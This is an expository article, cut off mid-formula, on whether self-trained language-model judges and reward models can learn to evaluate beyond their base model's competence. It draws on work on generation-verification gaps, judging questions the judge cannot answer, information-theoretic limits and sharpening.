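# Whether self-taught judges can learn to evaluate beyond the base model's own competence

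## What a self-taught judge is, and what exceeding the base model would mean

A self-taught judge is a language model that learns to evaluate answers from labels or rewards that it or its training loop produced without human annotation. The answers usually come from another language model or a copy of the same one. Developers want such judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive, and because on some tasks even experts now need help to tell good work from bad. It is still unclear whether this training can give a judge abilities its starting model lacked, or only elicits distinctions the model could already draw and makes them more consistent.

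### Judges, reward models and training on scores

Turning a language model into a judge can take nothing more than an instruction. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described two basic formats. In pairwise comparison the model reads a question and two answers and names the better one, or declares a tie. In single-answer grading it reads one answer and gives it a score. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) writes the pairwise version, without ties, as a function

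$$f_{\text{pair}}: (i, r_m, r_n) \mapsto s, \quad s \in \{m, n\}$$

where $i$ is the instruction, $r_m$ and $r_n$ are the two responses, and $s$ names the preferred one.

Pairwise comparison of ten answers to one question involves 45 pairs, and that number grows with the square of the number of answers, while single-answer grading needs only ten calls. But single-answer grading can miss small differences that a side-by-side reading would catch, and Zheng and colleagues expect its scores to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. In either format, the judge often writes out its reasoning before the verdict, which gives self-training more to work on than a single letter or number.

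A reward model is a more specialised judge, typically a language model altered so that it outputs one number in place of text. Developers train it on preference pairs: two answers to the same question, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". In the usual recipe the gap between the two scores sets the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins:

$$P(\text{chosen wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

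When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training increases the predicted probability of the preferred response across the whole set of pairs. In the classic setup, people provide the preference labels, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) is a book-length introduction to this approach. Here, "judge" covers both prompted language models and reward models, since the question about self-training is the same for each.

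A judge's output can feed back into training in two main ways. The simpler one is rejection sampling, in which a model writes several outputs, the judge (or some other test) grades them, and the developers discard the ones that fail. They then fine-tune the model, or train it further, on the rest so that it becomes more likely to produce similar outputs.

The other way is reinforcement learning. A model known as the policy writes answers, the judge scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more probable. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, write the goal as maximising the expected reward $\mathbb{E}[R(q, a)]$ over questions $q$ and the policy's answers $a$. In one widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the policy writes a group of answers to one question, and the method compares each answer's reward $r_i$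 with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the judge accepts six answers out of eight, scoring those 1 and the others 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each accepted answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each rejected one −1.73. If the judge gives all eight the same score, every score equals the mean, and the scores give the policy no direction on that question. The calculation doesn't check whether the scores are right, so training reinforces a wrongly accepted answer as strongly as a correctly accepted one.

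### The loop, and what enters it from outside

Self-training turns this machinery on the judge itself. The base model of such a loop is the model as it stood before the loop began, including any human-supervised training it had already received. (Elsewhere in the field "base model" often means a model fresh from pretraining, with no such supervision.) Designs vary a lot in detail, but most of them fit four steps:

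1. Produce answers. A model writes answers to a stock of questions, often in pairs that differ in quality.
2. Produce judgments. The current judge reads each answer or pair, usually several times over, and writes its reasoning and a verdict each time.
3. Select or reward judgments. Some rule settles which judgments count as correct, and the loop either keeps only those or gives them a higher reward.
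4. Retrain. Fine-tuning or reinforcement learning on the result yields a new judge, and the process starts again with it.

*Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, 2024) runs a loop of this kind on pairs of text answers, and *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) builds a version for judges of answers about images. *J-Zero* (2026) includes more of the process in the loop by training a question-setter, a solver and a judge together, starting from no data.

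Most of the difficulty is in step 3, which requires a way to decide which judgments are correct without human labels. One option is to take a majority vote among the judge's own verdicts, and another is to have a second copy of the model grade the reasoning. If the developers designed each pair so that one answer would be worse, they can count a judgment as correct when it prefers the other answer. For some questions, a program can check the final answer. These methods differ greatly in accuracy, and they also draw on different sources of information.

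An outside signal is any information in the loop that the base model did not supply, such as human labels, another model's text, the rules of a game, or a program that checks answers. Examples of such programs are a test suite that runs the code under review and a formal proof checker, which is about as strong as outside signals get. A vote among the judge's own verdicts contains no outside signal. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness and use "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without one.

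"Without human annotation" is therefore a narrower claim than "without outside signal", and much narrower than "without people". People may have written the questions in step 1, and somebody chose the evaluation prompt. Yang and colleagues use "scaling beyond human supervision" for a loop with fewer parts that people must keep supplying, and they say that human intent can still enter through objectives, initial data, tools and environments.

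Text from another model deserves particular suspicion, because if a stronger model writes the answers or the first round of judgments, the judge may absorb some of that model's competence. *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound* (Strozzi, 2026) argues that in self-improvement loops generally, if there is a stronger teacher anywhere in the chain, nobody can tell whether the loop itself produced the gain.

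### Four meanings of the base model's competence

"Beyond the base model's own competence" can mean at least four things, and a result can be impressive under one meaning but trivial under another.

- Single-judgment accuracy is how often the base model is right when it judges once.
- Best-effort accuracy is how often it is right when it gets more to work with: many sampled judgments and a vote, longer reasoning, a better prompt.
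- The true-label ceiling is the accuracy the same base model reaches as a judge after fine-tuning on correct labels.
- Solving ability is whether the base model can do the task whose results it is judging.

Solving ability is listed separately because a model that can solve a problem may still misjudge answers to it. Zheng and colleagues show GPT-4 misjudging answers to an elementary maths problem that it solves correctly when given the problem alone, apparently because the answers misled it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a related asymmetry, in which training a model to solve problems brings no matching gain in its ability to check its own solutions.

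The four differ in this invented example. A judge has to mark 100 proofs, each of a different theorem, as valid or flawed. The base model can prove 70 of the theorems itself, and it judges their proofs correctly in 8 readings out of 10. It cannot prove the other 30. The proofs of those all rest on a false lemma that the model tends to accept, so it judges them correctly in only 2 readings out of 10. Its single-judgment accuracy is 62% (on average, 56 proofs from the first group and 6 from the second). With a majority vote over fifteen readings of each proof, it gets practically all of the 70 right and practically all of the 30 wrong, for an accuracy of 70%. Assume for the moment that no better prompt exists, so 70% is also its best-effort accuracy, and that fine-tuning on correct verdicts would have taught it to spot the false lemma half the time, for a true-label ceiling of 85%.

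If the model is then trained on its own majority verdicts until it gives them on the first reading, its single-reading accuracy rises from 62% to 70%. This is a real improvement, and it saves compute because one reading now gives the verdict that used to take fifteen. But the new judge only matches the base model's majority vote. It remains 15 points below the true-label ceiling, and it correctly marks only the proofs of theorems that the base model could have proved itself. It has become worse on the 30 hard proofs, where it used to catch the false lemma in one reading out of five and now never catches it.

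### Elicitation, sharpening and acquisition

Training sharpened that judge, meaning that it moved the model's probability toward the outputs the model already rated highest. Sharpening helps where the model's top-rated verdict is right and hurts where it is wrong, so average accuracy can rise while a class of errors becomes entrenched. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026) describes self-training similarly, with a checking program as the filter. The filter selects successes and training shifts probability toward them, but where the search finds no acceptable output, there is nothing to train on.

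Elicitation is training that makes a model use an ability it already had. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) interprets earlier research as suggesting that relevant knowledge is often present in a model before its outputs reliably express it. Suppose the base model produces a counterexample to the false lemma when asked directly, but does not test lemmas when the prompt asks for a mark. Training it to test them would fix many of the 30 verdicts without teaching it any mathematics. But an instruction to test every lemma would have raised the base model's best-effort accuracy well above 70% before any training. The assumption that no better prompt existed would then be false, and elicitation could be mistaken for exceeding the base model because the baseline prompt was weak.

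The more ambitious goal is acquisition, which means gaining correct judgments that no amount of prompting, sampling or voting would draw from the base model. Strozzi explains that researchers who study problem-solving test for the equivalent by letting the base model attempt each problem many times and counting every problem it solves at least once as reachable. This test doesn't work unchanged for judging, because with only two possible verdicts, random guessing would produce the right one within a few tries. The fair comparison for a judge is the verdict the base model reaches with its best prompt and a vote over many samples.

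The meanings in dispute are therefore the true-label ceiling and solving ability. Hardly anyone doubts that self-training can beat single-judgment accuracy, since voting alone does that and training can teach the model to reproduce the vote's result in one judgment. Beating a measured best-effort figure is better evidence but seldom settles the question, because researchers try only a finite number of prompts and samples, and a critic can always propose another. Beating the true-label ceiling is harder to dismiss, because fine-tuning on correct labels should bring out most of what the model can already do as a judge and may also teach it something new. A self-taught judge that reached the ceiling would show that correct labels had little to add, and one that passed it would have gained something from the loop that those labels did not provide. The comparison has to be fair, since a ceiling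 measured with a few thousand labels is low, and a loop that generates ten times as many examples might pass it through quantity alone. Solving ability matters for a more practical reason. Many people want self-taught judges to supervise policies that have become more capable than the base model, and a judge that is reliable only on tasks the base model can do is of little use for that.

### The two positions

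Chen and colleagues view every self-improvement loop as depending on the assumption that some signal can substitute for human judgment. They think the most consequential open question about these loops is whether self-training a verifier removes the circularity or only moves it elsewhere.

Sceptics hold that self-training only elicits and sharpens abilities the base model already has. The judge's labels come from the same weights as its mistakes, so where the base model is wrong more often than right, selecting labels by its own verdicts keeps the wrong ones, and further rounds provide nothing to correct them. If a self-taught judge gains abilities that nobody could have elicited from the base model, a sceptic will look for an outside signal in the training that explains them.

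The optimistic view is that checking work is often easier than producing it, so a model can judge work it could not have written. Even a modest advantage of this kind may be enough for repeated improvement, with each round of training producing a better judge that gives more accurate labels on somewhat harder cases for the next round. The base model also does not need to contain the correct verdict on every hard case beforehand, because habits learned on easy cases may carry over.

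The two views predict different results for the 30 proofs with the false lemma. A sceptic expects the judge to keep accepting them as long as its own verdicts are the only guide. An optimist expects it to start rejecting some of them, because a judge that has learned to read the other 70 line by line may start to question a lemma it used to accept.

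## When checking an answer is easier than producing one

The main argument for optimism comes from computational complexity. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku grid by looking for repeats in each row, column and box. Filling the grid in can mean trying and abandoning many partial solutions, and with every known method their number can grow explosively as the grids get larger. Complexity theorists call the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly NP, and the class that can be solved quickly P. Most believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

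A person who can't recall a name may still pick it out of a list, and many readers who could never write a good novel can recognise one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, sort such gaps between checking and producing into computational, factual and aesthetic ones. They add a reason specific to language models. A verdict is usually a choice among a few tokens (the units of text a model writes), while an answer is a long sequence in which every token is another chance to make a mistake.

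These arguments show that competent checking can be easier than competent solving, but researchers still have to measure whether a given language model is a competent checker.

### The generation-verification gap

The usual measure comes from Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*. They define the generation-verification gap as the gain in answer quality from reweighting or filtering a model's answers by a judge's scores:

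$$\text{gap}(f, g) = J(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the answers and $g$ is the judge. $J(f)$ is the average true quality of $f$'s answers over all questions, and on a maths test it is simply the share that are correct. $\hat{u}_g(x, y)$ is the score that the judge gives to answer $y$ on question $x$, which may be wrong. The function $w$ turns each score into a weight. In rejection sampling the weight is 1 for scores above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Finally, $f[w(\hat{u}_g)]$ is the distribution of answers after multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling:

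$$f[w(\hat{u}_g)](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x) \cdot w(\hat{u}_g(x, y))$$

When one model plays both parts, $f = g$ and the result is that model's gap over itself.

Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 40% of the time. As a judge, it accepts 80% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones (its false-positive rate). Out of every 100 answers, it accepts 32 correct and 18 wrong ones, so 64% of the accepted answers are correct, a gap of 24 points over the original 40%. On an easier question, the model is right 90% of the time and judges at the same rates as before. It accepts 72 correct answers and 3 wrong ones, so 96% of the accepted answers are correct and the gap is 6 points. Averaged over the two questions, $J$ rises from 65% to 80%, a gap of 15 points.

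The judge was equally discriminating on both questions, but the easy one left it less to fix. Song and colleagues therefore also define a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible there:

$$\text{gap}_{\text{rel}}(f, g) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{a'_x - a_x}{U_{\max} - a_x}\right]$$

where $a_x$ is the average quality of the answers to question $x$ before reweighting, $a'_x$ is the average afterwards, and $U_{\max}$ is the best possible quality. In the example this gives 24/60 = 0.40 on the hard question and 6/10 = 0.60 on the easy one, for a relative gap of 0.50.

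The bar for a positive gap is low. If the model is right with probability $a$, and the judge accepts correct answers at rate $t$ and wrong ones at rate $s$, filtering changes the accuracy to

$$\frac{at}{at + (1-a)s}$$

which is higher than $a$ whenever $t > s$, as long as the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. A judge that accepted 50% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones would give the right verdict only 56% of the time on the hard question. It would still lift the accuracy of the surviving answers from 40% to about 45%. A very mediocre judge can therefore be useful for training a generator, which is a large part of why self-improvement works at all.

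### Where the gap appears

Song and colleagues ran their main experiments on Qwen, Llama and Yi models that had been pretrained but not instruction-tuned, so that instruction tuning wouldn't confound the results. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then judged each answer once. The researchers tested several methods of judging. In multiple-choice verification, the score is the probability the model assigns to the word "Correct". In chain-of-thought verification, the model writes out its reasons and then gives a score from 1 to 10 or a yes-or-no verdict. They also ran knockout tournaments in which the model compared answers in pairs. The main tests were GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the harder MATH benchmark.

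The smallest models, Qwen-1.5 0.5B and Llama-2 7B, showed zero or negative gaps under nearly every method, even though they solved a fair number of the problems. Among larger models, the relative gap under chain-of-thought scoring rose steadily with pretraining compute, and Song and colleagues conjecture that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that compute. The absolute gap showed no such trend. Multiple-choice verification was less dependable, and even some mid-sized models, such as Llama-3 8B, gained nothing from it in some settings.

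Complexity theory was a poor guide to which tasks would show a gap. On 288 Sudoku puzzles with four-by-four grids, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 solved 8.8%, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing, although checking such a grid only means looking for repeats in twelve groups of four numbers. The same small models could often improve on school maths, where marking an answer is not obviously easier than producing one. Song and colleagues offer the after-the-fact explanation that pretraining data may contain a lot of marked maths and very little marked Sudoku.

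On trivia questions, models of every size gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. The largest Qwen-2 answered 41% of the Natural Questions dataset correctly, and its gap stayed below one point. Song and colleagues reason that a model's training data either contained the relevant fact or did not, so checking the answer adds little.

Davidson and colleagues complicate that explanation. They invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and fine-tuned eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. During training, they tested whether each model could produce the fact when asked, and whether it could accept the true statement and reject a corrupted one. Models in every family learned to verify the facts before they learned to produce them, and for a while some verified well above chance while producing almost none. Continued training on unrelated facts also damaged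 generation more than verification. The researchers found a similar progression when they asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models about past stock prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. The models could neither produce nor verify thinly covered facts. With better coverage they could verify the answer, and with the best coverage they could also produce it.

So a factual gap does exist, at least for partly learned facts. The two studies can both be right because they gave the judge different answers to evaluate. Davidson and colleagues gave the model the correct answer and asked whether it was correct, whereas Song and colleagues let the judge choose only among answers the model had written. A model that would recognise a name but never writes it gains nothing from filtering, since the name is never among the candidates ($a = 0$ in the formula above). To use that recognition, a loop needs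 another source of candidate answers, which could itself be an outside signal.

Song and colleagues also had different models judge each other's answers. The gap grew when only the judge got larger and shrank when only the generator did, because a stronger generator's remaining mistakes are harder to spot. When a smaller model judged a larger one, the gap was not reliably positive. This is discouraging for supervising a strong model with a judge built from a weaker one, although none of these judges had been trained to judge.

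### How a generator catches up with its judge

When Song and colleagues retrained Qwen-1.5 models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on school maths answers that the models had accepted as correct, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. It shrank at a similar rate for all sizes. With multiple-choice verification, the gap was nearly gone after one round. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts but less likely to solve it within many, which suggests that training was removing rare correct answers along with the wrong ones.

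This can happen in two different ways, and the hard question from the example illustrates both. Suppose the model retrains on its accepted answers until it is right 64% of the time. If the judge's mistakes are independent each time it reads an answer, its acceptance rates stay the same, and the next two rounds of filtering raise accuracy to 83% and then 93%. A judge that never improved would therefore bring the generator close to perfect accuracy. But if the judge accepts the same wrong answers every time, the only wrong answers left after the first round are ones it will accept again, so the next filter removes nothing and accuracy stays at 64%.

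Real judges presumably make both kinds of mistake. Song and colleagues suspect that their models converged on incorrect answers to certain questions, which is closer to repeated errors and is what one would expect from sharpening.

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turned this catching-up process into a pair of equations:

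$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k(U_s - U_v) - b$$

$U_s$ is the model's average uncertainty about its ordinary answers, measured by how little probability it gives them. $U_v$ is its uncertainty about the answers selected with the help of its own scores. Lower is better for both. $E$ works like potential energy in physics, in that both uncertainties fall faster when the gap between them is wider. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how strongly $U_s$ and $U_v$ respond to $E$, while $k$ and $b$ relate the gap to $E$. Sun and colleagues assume that $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so $U_s$ falls faster than $U_v$. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the gap shrinks exponentially at the rate $k(\alpha - \beta)$, and both uncertainties level off.

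Over ten epochs of training Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the exponential curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in uncertainty. The model's accuracy on the training questions rose from 30% to 45% on MATH and from 73% to 89% on GSM8K.

The equations assume that the verifier improves along with the solver, so the fall in $U_v$ is not evidence that it does. Sun and colleagues take this improvement from earlier observations without deriving it. With $b = 0$, a starting $U_s$ of 1.0 and a starting $U_v$ of 0.6, $U_s$ falls to the verifier's level of 0.6 and stops if $\beta$ is zero. If $\beta$ is a third of $\alpha$, both end at 0.4. In this case, $U_s$ falls below the verifier's starting level only if $\beta$ is above zero.

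Another problem with $U_v$ is that it rises when the generator produces better answers, because Sun and colleagues define verifier capability as the quality of the answers that survive selection. In the coin-flip case above, the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 64% to 83% to 93% while the judge's ability to tell right from wrong stayed the same. The paper's selection rule makes this worse. Among the answers that pass a score threshold, it picks the one to which the model gives the highest probability per token, so a model that only became more confident would register as a better verifier.

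### A gap for judgments

The generation-verification gap explains how a generator can improve until it matches its own judge. Whether the judge can improve is a separate question, and it requires a gap of a different kind. The same formula works one level up. Let $f_J$ be the judge, which now writes judgments in place of answers, and let $c$ be a checker that scores those judgments:

$$\text{gap}(f_J, c) = J(f_J[w(\hat{u}_c)]) - J(f_J)$$

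$J$ now measures the share of judgments that are correct. For this gap to be positive, the checker must accept correct judgments more often than incorrect ones. If the checker is a copy of the judge, marking a judgment must be easier than making it. RecurSE, a loop that trains a judge on the marks it gives its own judgments, depends on this.

The usual reasons to expect checking to be easier than producing mostly don't apply to a judge's verdict. A Sudoku is hard to solve because there are so many grids to search, and checking a finished grid avoids that search. A verdict has only two possible values, so there is no search to avoid. The checker also doesn't gain from having only a few tokens to choose among, because the judge already had that advantage. If the judge returns only a letter naming the better answer, checking that letter means comparing the two answers again, with the same knowledge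 and probably the same mistakes.

Written reasoning can restore some of the asymmetry. The base model rejects the 30 invented proofs with the false lemma in only 2 readings out of 10. If each rejection states a counterexample that the checker can confirm by substituting the numbers into the lemma, the checker would keep the two correct judgments and discard the eight wrong ones. The loop could then train on verdicts that the base model rarely reaches, and the judge would improve on proofs where voting makes it worse.

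This works much better for some judgments than for others. When a judge says a proof contains an error, it can point to the error, and the checker needs to look only there. Properly checking a verdict that the proof has no errors means rereading the whole proof. So checking a judgment should be easier than producing it mainly when the judge has found a specific flaw. The checker must also be able to recognise the flaw once the judge names it. If it reads a counterexample to a lemma and still accepts the lemma, the loop keeps the wrong verdicts.

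A model that gets better at answering might also get better at judging. Song and colleagues allow that practice on simple tasks might help with harder ones, but the only extra gain they observed came from models learning to put answers in the required format. Davidson and colleagues found a case where a change in a model's answers did not fully carry over to its judgments. They taught their models an invented fact, then continued training on a version with a different answer. When asked the question, the models gave the new answer, but as judges they still accepted the old answer as well as the new one. The training data contained no indication that the old answer was now wrong.

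### Judging questions the judge cannot answer

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether prompted judges can mark answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Financial professionals wrote 160 business and finance questions with worked answers, and the researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from an existing benchmark. They first corrected that benchmark's GPT-4-written reference answers, 15 of which were wrong or badly reasoned. Six models answered all 200 questions, and human annotators marked each answer for correctness. Five of the six models then acted as judges, with each verdict decided by a majority vote over five judgments.

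Because every judge had also sat the test, Krumdick and colleagues could separate the questions it had answered correctly from those it had got wrong. They measured agreement with the experts by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. These are their results for picking the correct answer from a pair:

| Judge | Questions it answered correctly, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, own answer as reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
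|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

All five judges were much worse at marking answers to questions they had got wrong themselves. A correct reference restored most of the agreement on the same questions (last column), which counts against the explanation that those questions were simply harder for anyone to mark. The judges apparently lacked the answer, and consulting their own solutions didn't help and usually made their marking worse. So when judges worked alone, their ability to mark these answers depended heavily on their ability to produce a correct one.

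The dependence was not total, since GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 had a modest but clear advantage over chance when judging pairs of answers to questions they had got wrong. But each pair contained exactly one correct answer, and the judges could rely on that. When they marked answers to these questions one at a time, with no reference, agreement fell to between 0.03 and 0.18. A single failed attempt also doesn't prove that a model can't answer a question, so some of the remaining agreement may come from questions the judge would have solved on another try. The figures show a strong link between solving and judging accuracy, but they are too imprecise to establish that solving accuracy sets a strict upper bound on judging accuracy.

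Two of their other findings matter for a loop in which one model both writes and judges answers. First, judges on average wrongly accepted their own incorrect answers more often than other models' incorrect answers, especially when they had no reference or used one they had written themselves. Second, whether a reference was correct mattered far more than who wrote it, and a wrong reference could be worse than none. On the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, average agreement across the judges was 0.46 without a reference and 0.21 with one that the researchers had deliberately corrupted. Agreement was 0.61 with references that GPT-4o wrote and humans verified, close to the 0.69 with human-written ones.

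Krumdick and colleagues tested older models, which they prompted but did not train to judge. Training could in principle teach a model to find errors in work it couldn't have produced, and some recent results look like a step toward that. Abbasloo and Cheng (2026), in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B to argue with themselves. The model answers a question, then writes the strongest case it can for a different answer. It then judges whether that alternative is right and commits to a final answer. Before training, both models gave up correct answers far too easily. When their first answer was right and a challenger's was wrong, Qwen ended on the right answer 53% of the time and Gemma 25%. After training, the figures were 89% and 90%.

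Some of this was stubbornness, since the trained models switched to the right answer only 53% and 55% of the time when the challenger was right, down from 84% and 93%. Abbasloo and Cheng checked for this by comparing the odds that a model holds its position when it should with the odds that it holds when it shouldn't. A model that ignored the challenge would have a ratio of 1. Training raised the ratio from 6.0 to 9.1 for Qwen and from 4.6 to 10.6 for Gemma, so the models got better at telling good challenges from bad ones, but by less than the raw holding rates suggest. They also biased the untrained Gemma model toward its first answer until it switched as rarely as the trained one. Given identical answers and challenges, it still trailed the trained model by 4 to 8 points.

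The gain didn't come from better answering. Abbasloo and Cheng trained another copy of each model only to answer correctly, on the same data. Its first answers improved, but it handled challenges slightly worse. A copy trained with a reward for correctly judging its own answer before committing to it didn't get better at handling challenges either. On nine public benchmarks, the self-arguing Qwen model settled on the right answer after a challenge 55.9% of the time, against 50.0% for the base model and 52.2% for a majority vote over 64 of the base model's samples. That is some evidence of acquisition, since neither voting nor a prompt to reconsider raised the base model to the same performance.

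The model supplied its own opposition, and a larger model's objections worked no better. It did not supply its own marks. Abbasloo and Cheng reward each ruling by the rule

$$c_v = \mathbf{1}[v = V(A; y^*)]$$

where $v$ is the model's verdict on the opposing case $A$, and $V$ checks whether the answer proposed in $A$ exactly matches the reference answer $y^*$. The ruling earns credit only if it agrees with the answer key, and so does the final answer. Abbasloo and Cheng can fairly say that the training used no preference data and no second model, but the reference answers are still an outside signal. Their results show that a model can learn to judge arguments better when something else knows which side is right.

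Even with that help, the trained models closed only about a third of the gap to perfect decisions. Abbasloo and Cheng attribute part of the shortfall to questions the model cannot answer correctly, which they think it cannot judge correctly either. They don't test this separately, but it fits the pattern Krumdick and colleagues found. A loop without an answer key would need another way to mark rulings on those questions, because the model's own marks are least trustworthy there.

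## Whether self-training can add information

Abbasloo and Cheng's answer key could contain facts that the model's weights did not. A sceptic can argue that every self-training loop needs such a source, because a model that learns from nothing but its own outputs only rearranges information it already has. This argument rests on the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory.

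### What the data-processing inequality covers

The theorem concerns mutual information. $I(X;Y)$ is the number of bits by which knowing $Y$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A fair coin toss carries one bit of uncertainty. An accurate report of the result removes all of it, and a report that is right half the time removes none. Suppose a second person hears only the report and writes a summary. This is a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ in which each step depends only on the one before, and the inequality says that

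$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

No amount of editing can make the summary more informative about the toss than the report was.

A self-training loop without an outside signal has the same shape. Let $M$ be the facts that the judge should get right, $W_0$ the base model's weights, and $D$ the questions and answers the judge reads. The loop samples verdicts, selects some and retrains, using nothing except $W_0$, $D$ and random numbers. After any number of rounds $n$, the trained weights $W_n$ satisfy

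$$I(M; W_n) \le I(M; W_0, D)$$

This bound applies to voting, longer reasoning and cleverer selection rules because they only process the same inputs. An outside signal avoids the bound by adding new information about $M$ partway through.

The limit is serious for facts about the world. If nothing in the weights or the questions bears on whether a drug worked in a particular trial, no amount of self-training will teach the judge to grade claims about that trial. People's preferences are also facts about the world, so the same limit applies to judging which of two answers people would prefer.

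The inequality is much less restrictive for mathematics. The text of a proof determines whether the proof is valid, so $D$ contains all the information about validity and the right-hand side is as large as it can be. The inequality therefore can't rule out a judge that learns to reject the 30 invented proofs with the false lemma. The obstacle for such a judge is working out what the text implies.

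Mutual information also differs from accuracy. A judge that always gives the wrong verdict carries as much information as a perfect one, because reversing its verdicts would make them all correct. So accuracy can rise a long way without new information, provided that something in the training loop indicates which way to change the verdicts.

Plain copying provides no such direction. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider a successor $\pi'$ that trains on unselected samples from a model $\pi$. Its expected loss is

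$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[-\log \pi'(y)] = H(\pi) + D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi')$$

The first term is the randomness of $\pi$ itself, which the successor can't change. The second measures how far the successor differs from $\pi$, so the best possible successor is an exact copy. If a judge gives the right verdict in 65% of its readings of an item and then trains on all those readings, it still gives the right verdict 65% of the time.

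With a finite number of samples, chance changes the copy slightly in each round. Zenil and colleagues show that repeated resampling without correction gradually removes variety until only one output is left. In the same simple model, the judge would eventually settle on one verdict for the item, which would have a 65% chance of being right. The judge would then be completely certain but, on average, no more accurate than before. Any improvement has to come from the rule that selects which samples to train on.

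### Hidden knowledge and sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that self-training can't create information, but argue that a model may hold knowledge that takes a lot of computation to extract, and that training can make this knowledge easy to use. A language model can easily compute the probability it assigns to a given response, but finding its most probable response is intractable in the worst case, and ordinary sampling may rarely produce it. If that response tends to be good, a self-training loop can search for it once during training so that later users don't have to.

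The theory starts with a self-reward $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$, a score for response $y$ to prompt $x$ that comes from the base model alone. It can be the log-probability of the response, the share of sampled responses that reach the same final answer, or the score the model gives when prompted to act as a judge.

One way to sharpen a model is to fine-tune it on the best-scoring response out of many. Another is reinforcement learning with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The ideal result of the second method is a tilted version of the base distribution:

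$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller $\beta$ allows more tilting. A one-point advantage in self-reward multiplies a response's odds against a rival by about 2.7 when $\beta = 1$ and by about 7.4 when $\beta = 0.5$.

Whatever the reward, a response with zero probability in the base model still has zero probability after tilting. Good responses must already have some probability, and in practice they must have enough for sampling to find them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

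$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

In their main analysis, the self-reward is the log-probability, and $y^\star(x)$ is the base model's most probable response. If that response has a probability of one in a thousand on every prompt, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, a method that works by sampling responses and observing their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual responses can avoid this dependence on the coefficient when the family of models has a helpful structure, but it still only finds the base model's most probable response more efficiently.

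None of these theorems implies that the favourite is correct. Huang and colleagues tested this empirically by sampling up to 50 responses per prompt and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. This beat greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token, for many combinations of model and task. Fine-tuning on the selected responses made part of the gain permanent. Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding, although the researchers had picked promising combinations to train and reported the best checkpoint of each run.

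In other cases, more samples made the results worse. Sometimes the model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be a useful guide. At other times, the rule favoured short responses, which are more probable but leave less room for reasoning.

### From answers to verdicts

The same theory applies to a judge if the response is a verdict. Let $p$ be the probability that the judge gives the right verdict on one reading of an item, and $p'$ the probability after tilting. Then

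$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \exp\!\left(\frac{r_{\text{right}} - r_{\text{wrong}}}{\beta}\right)$$

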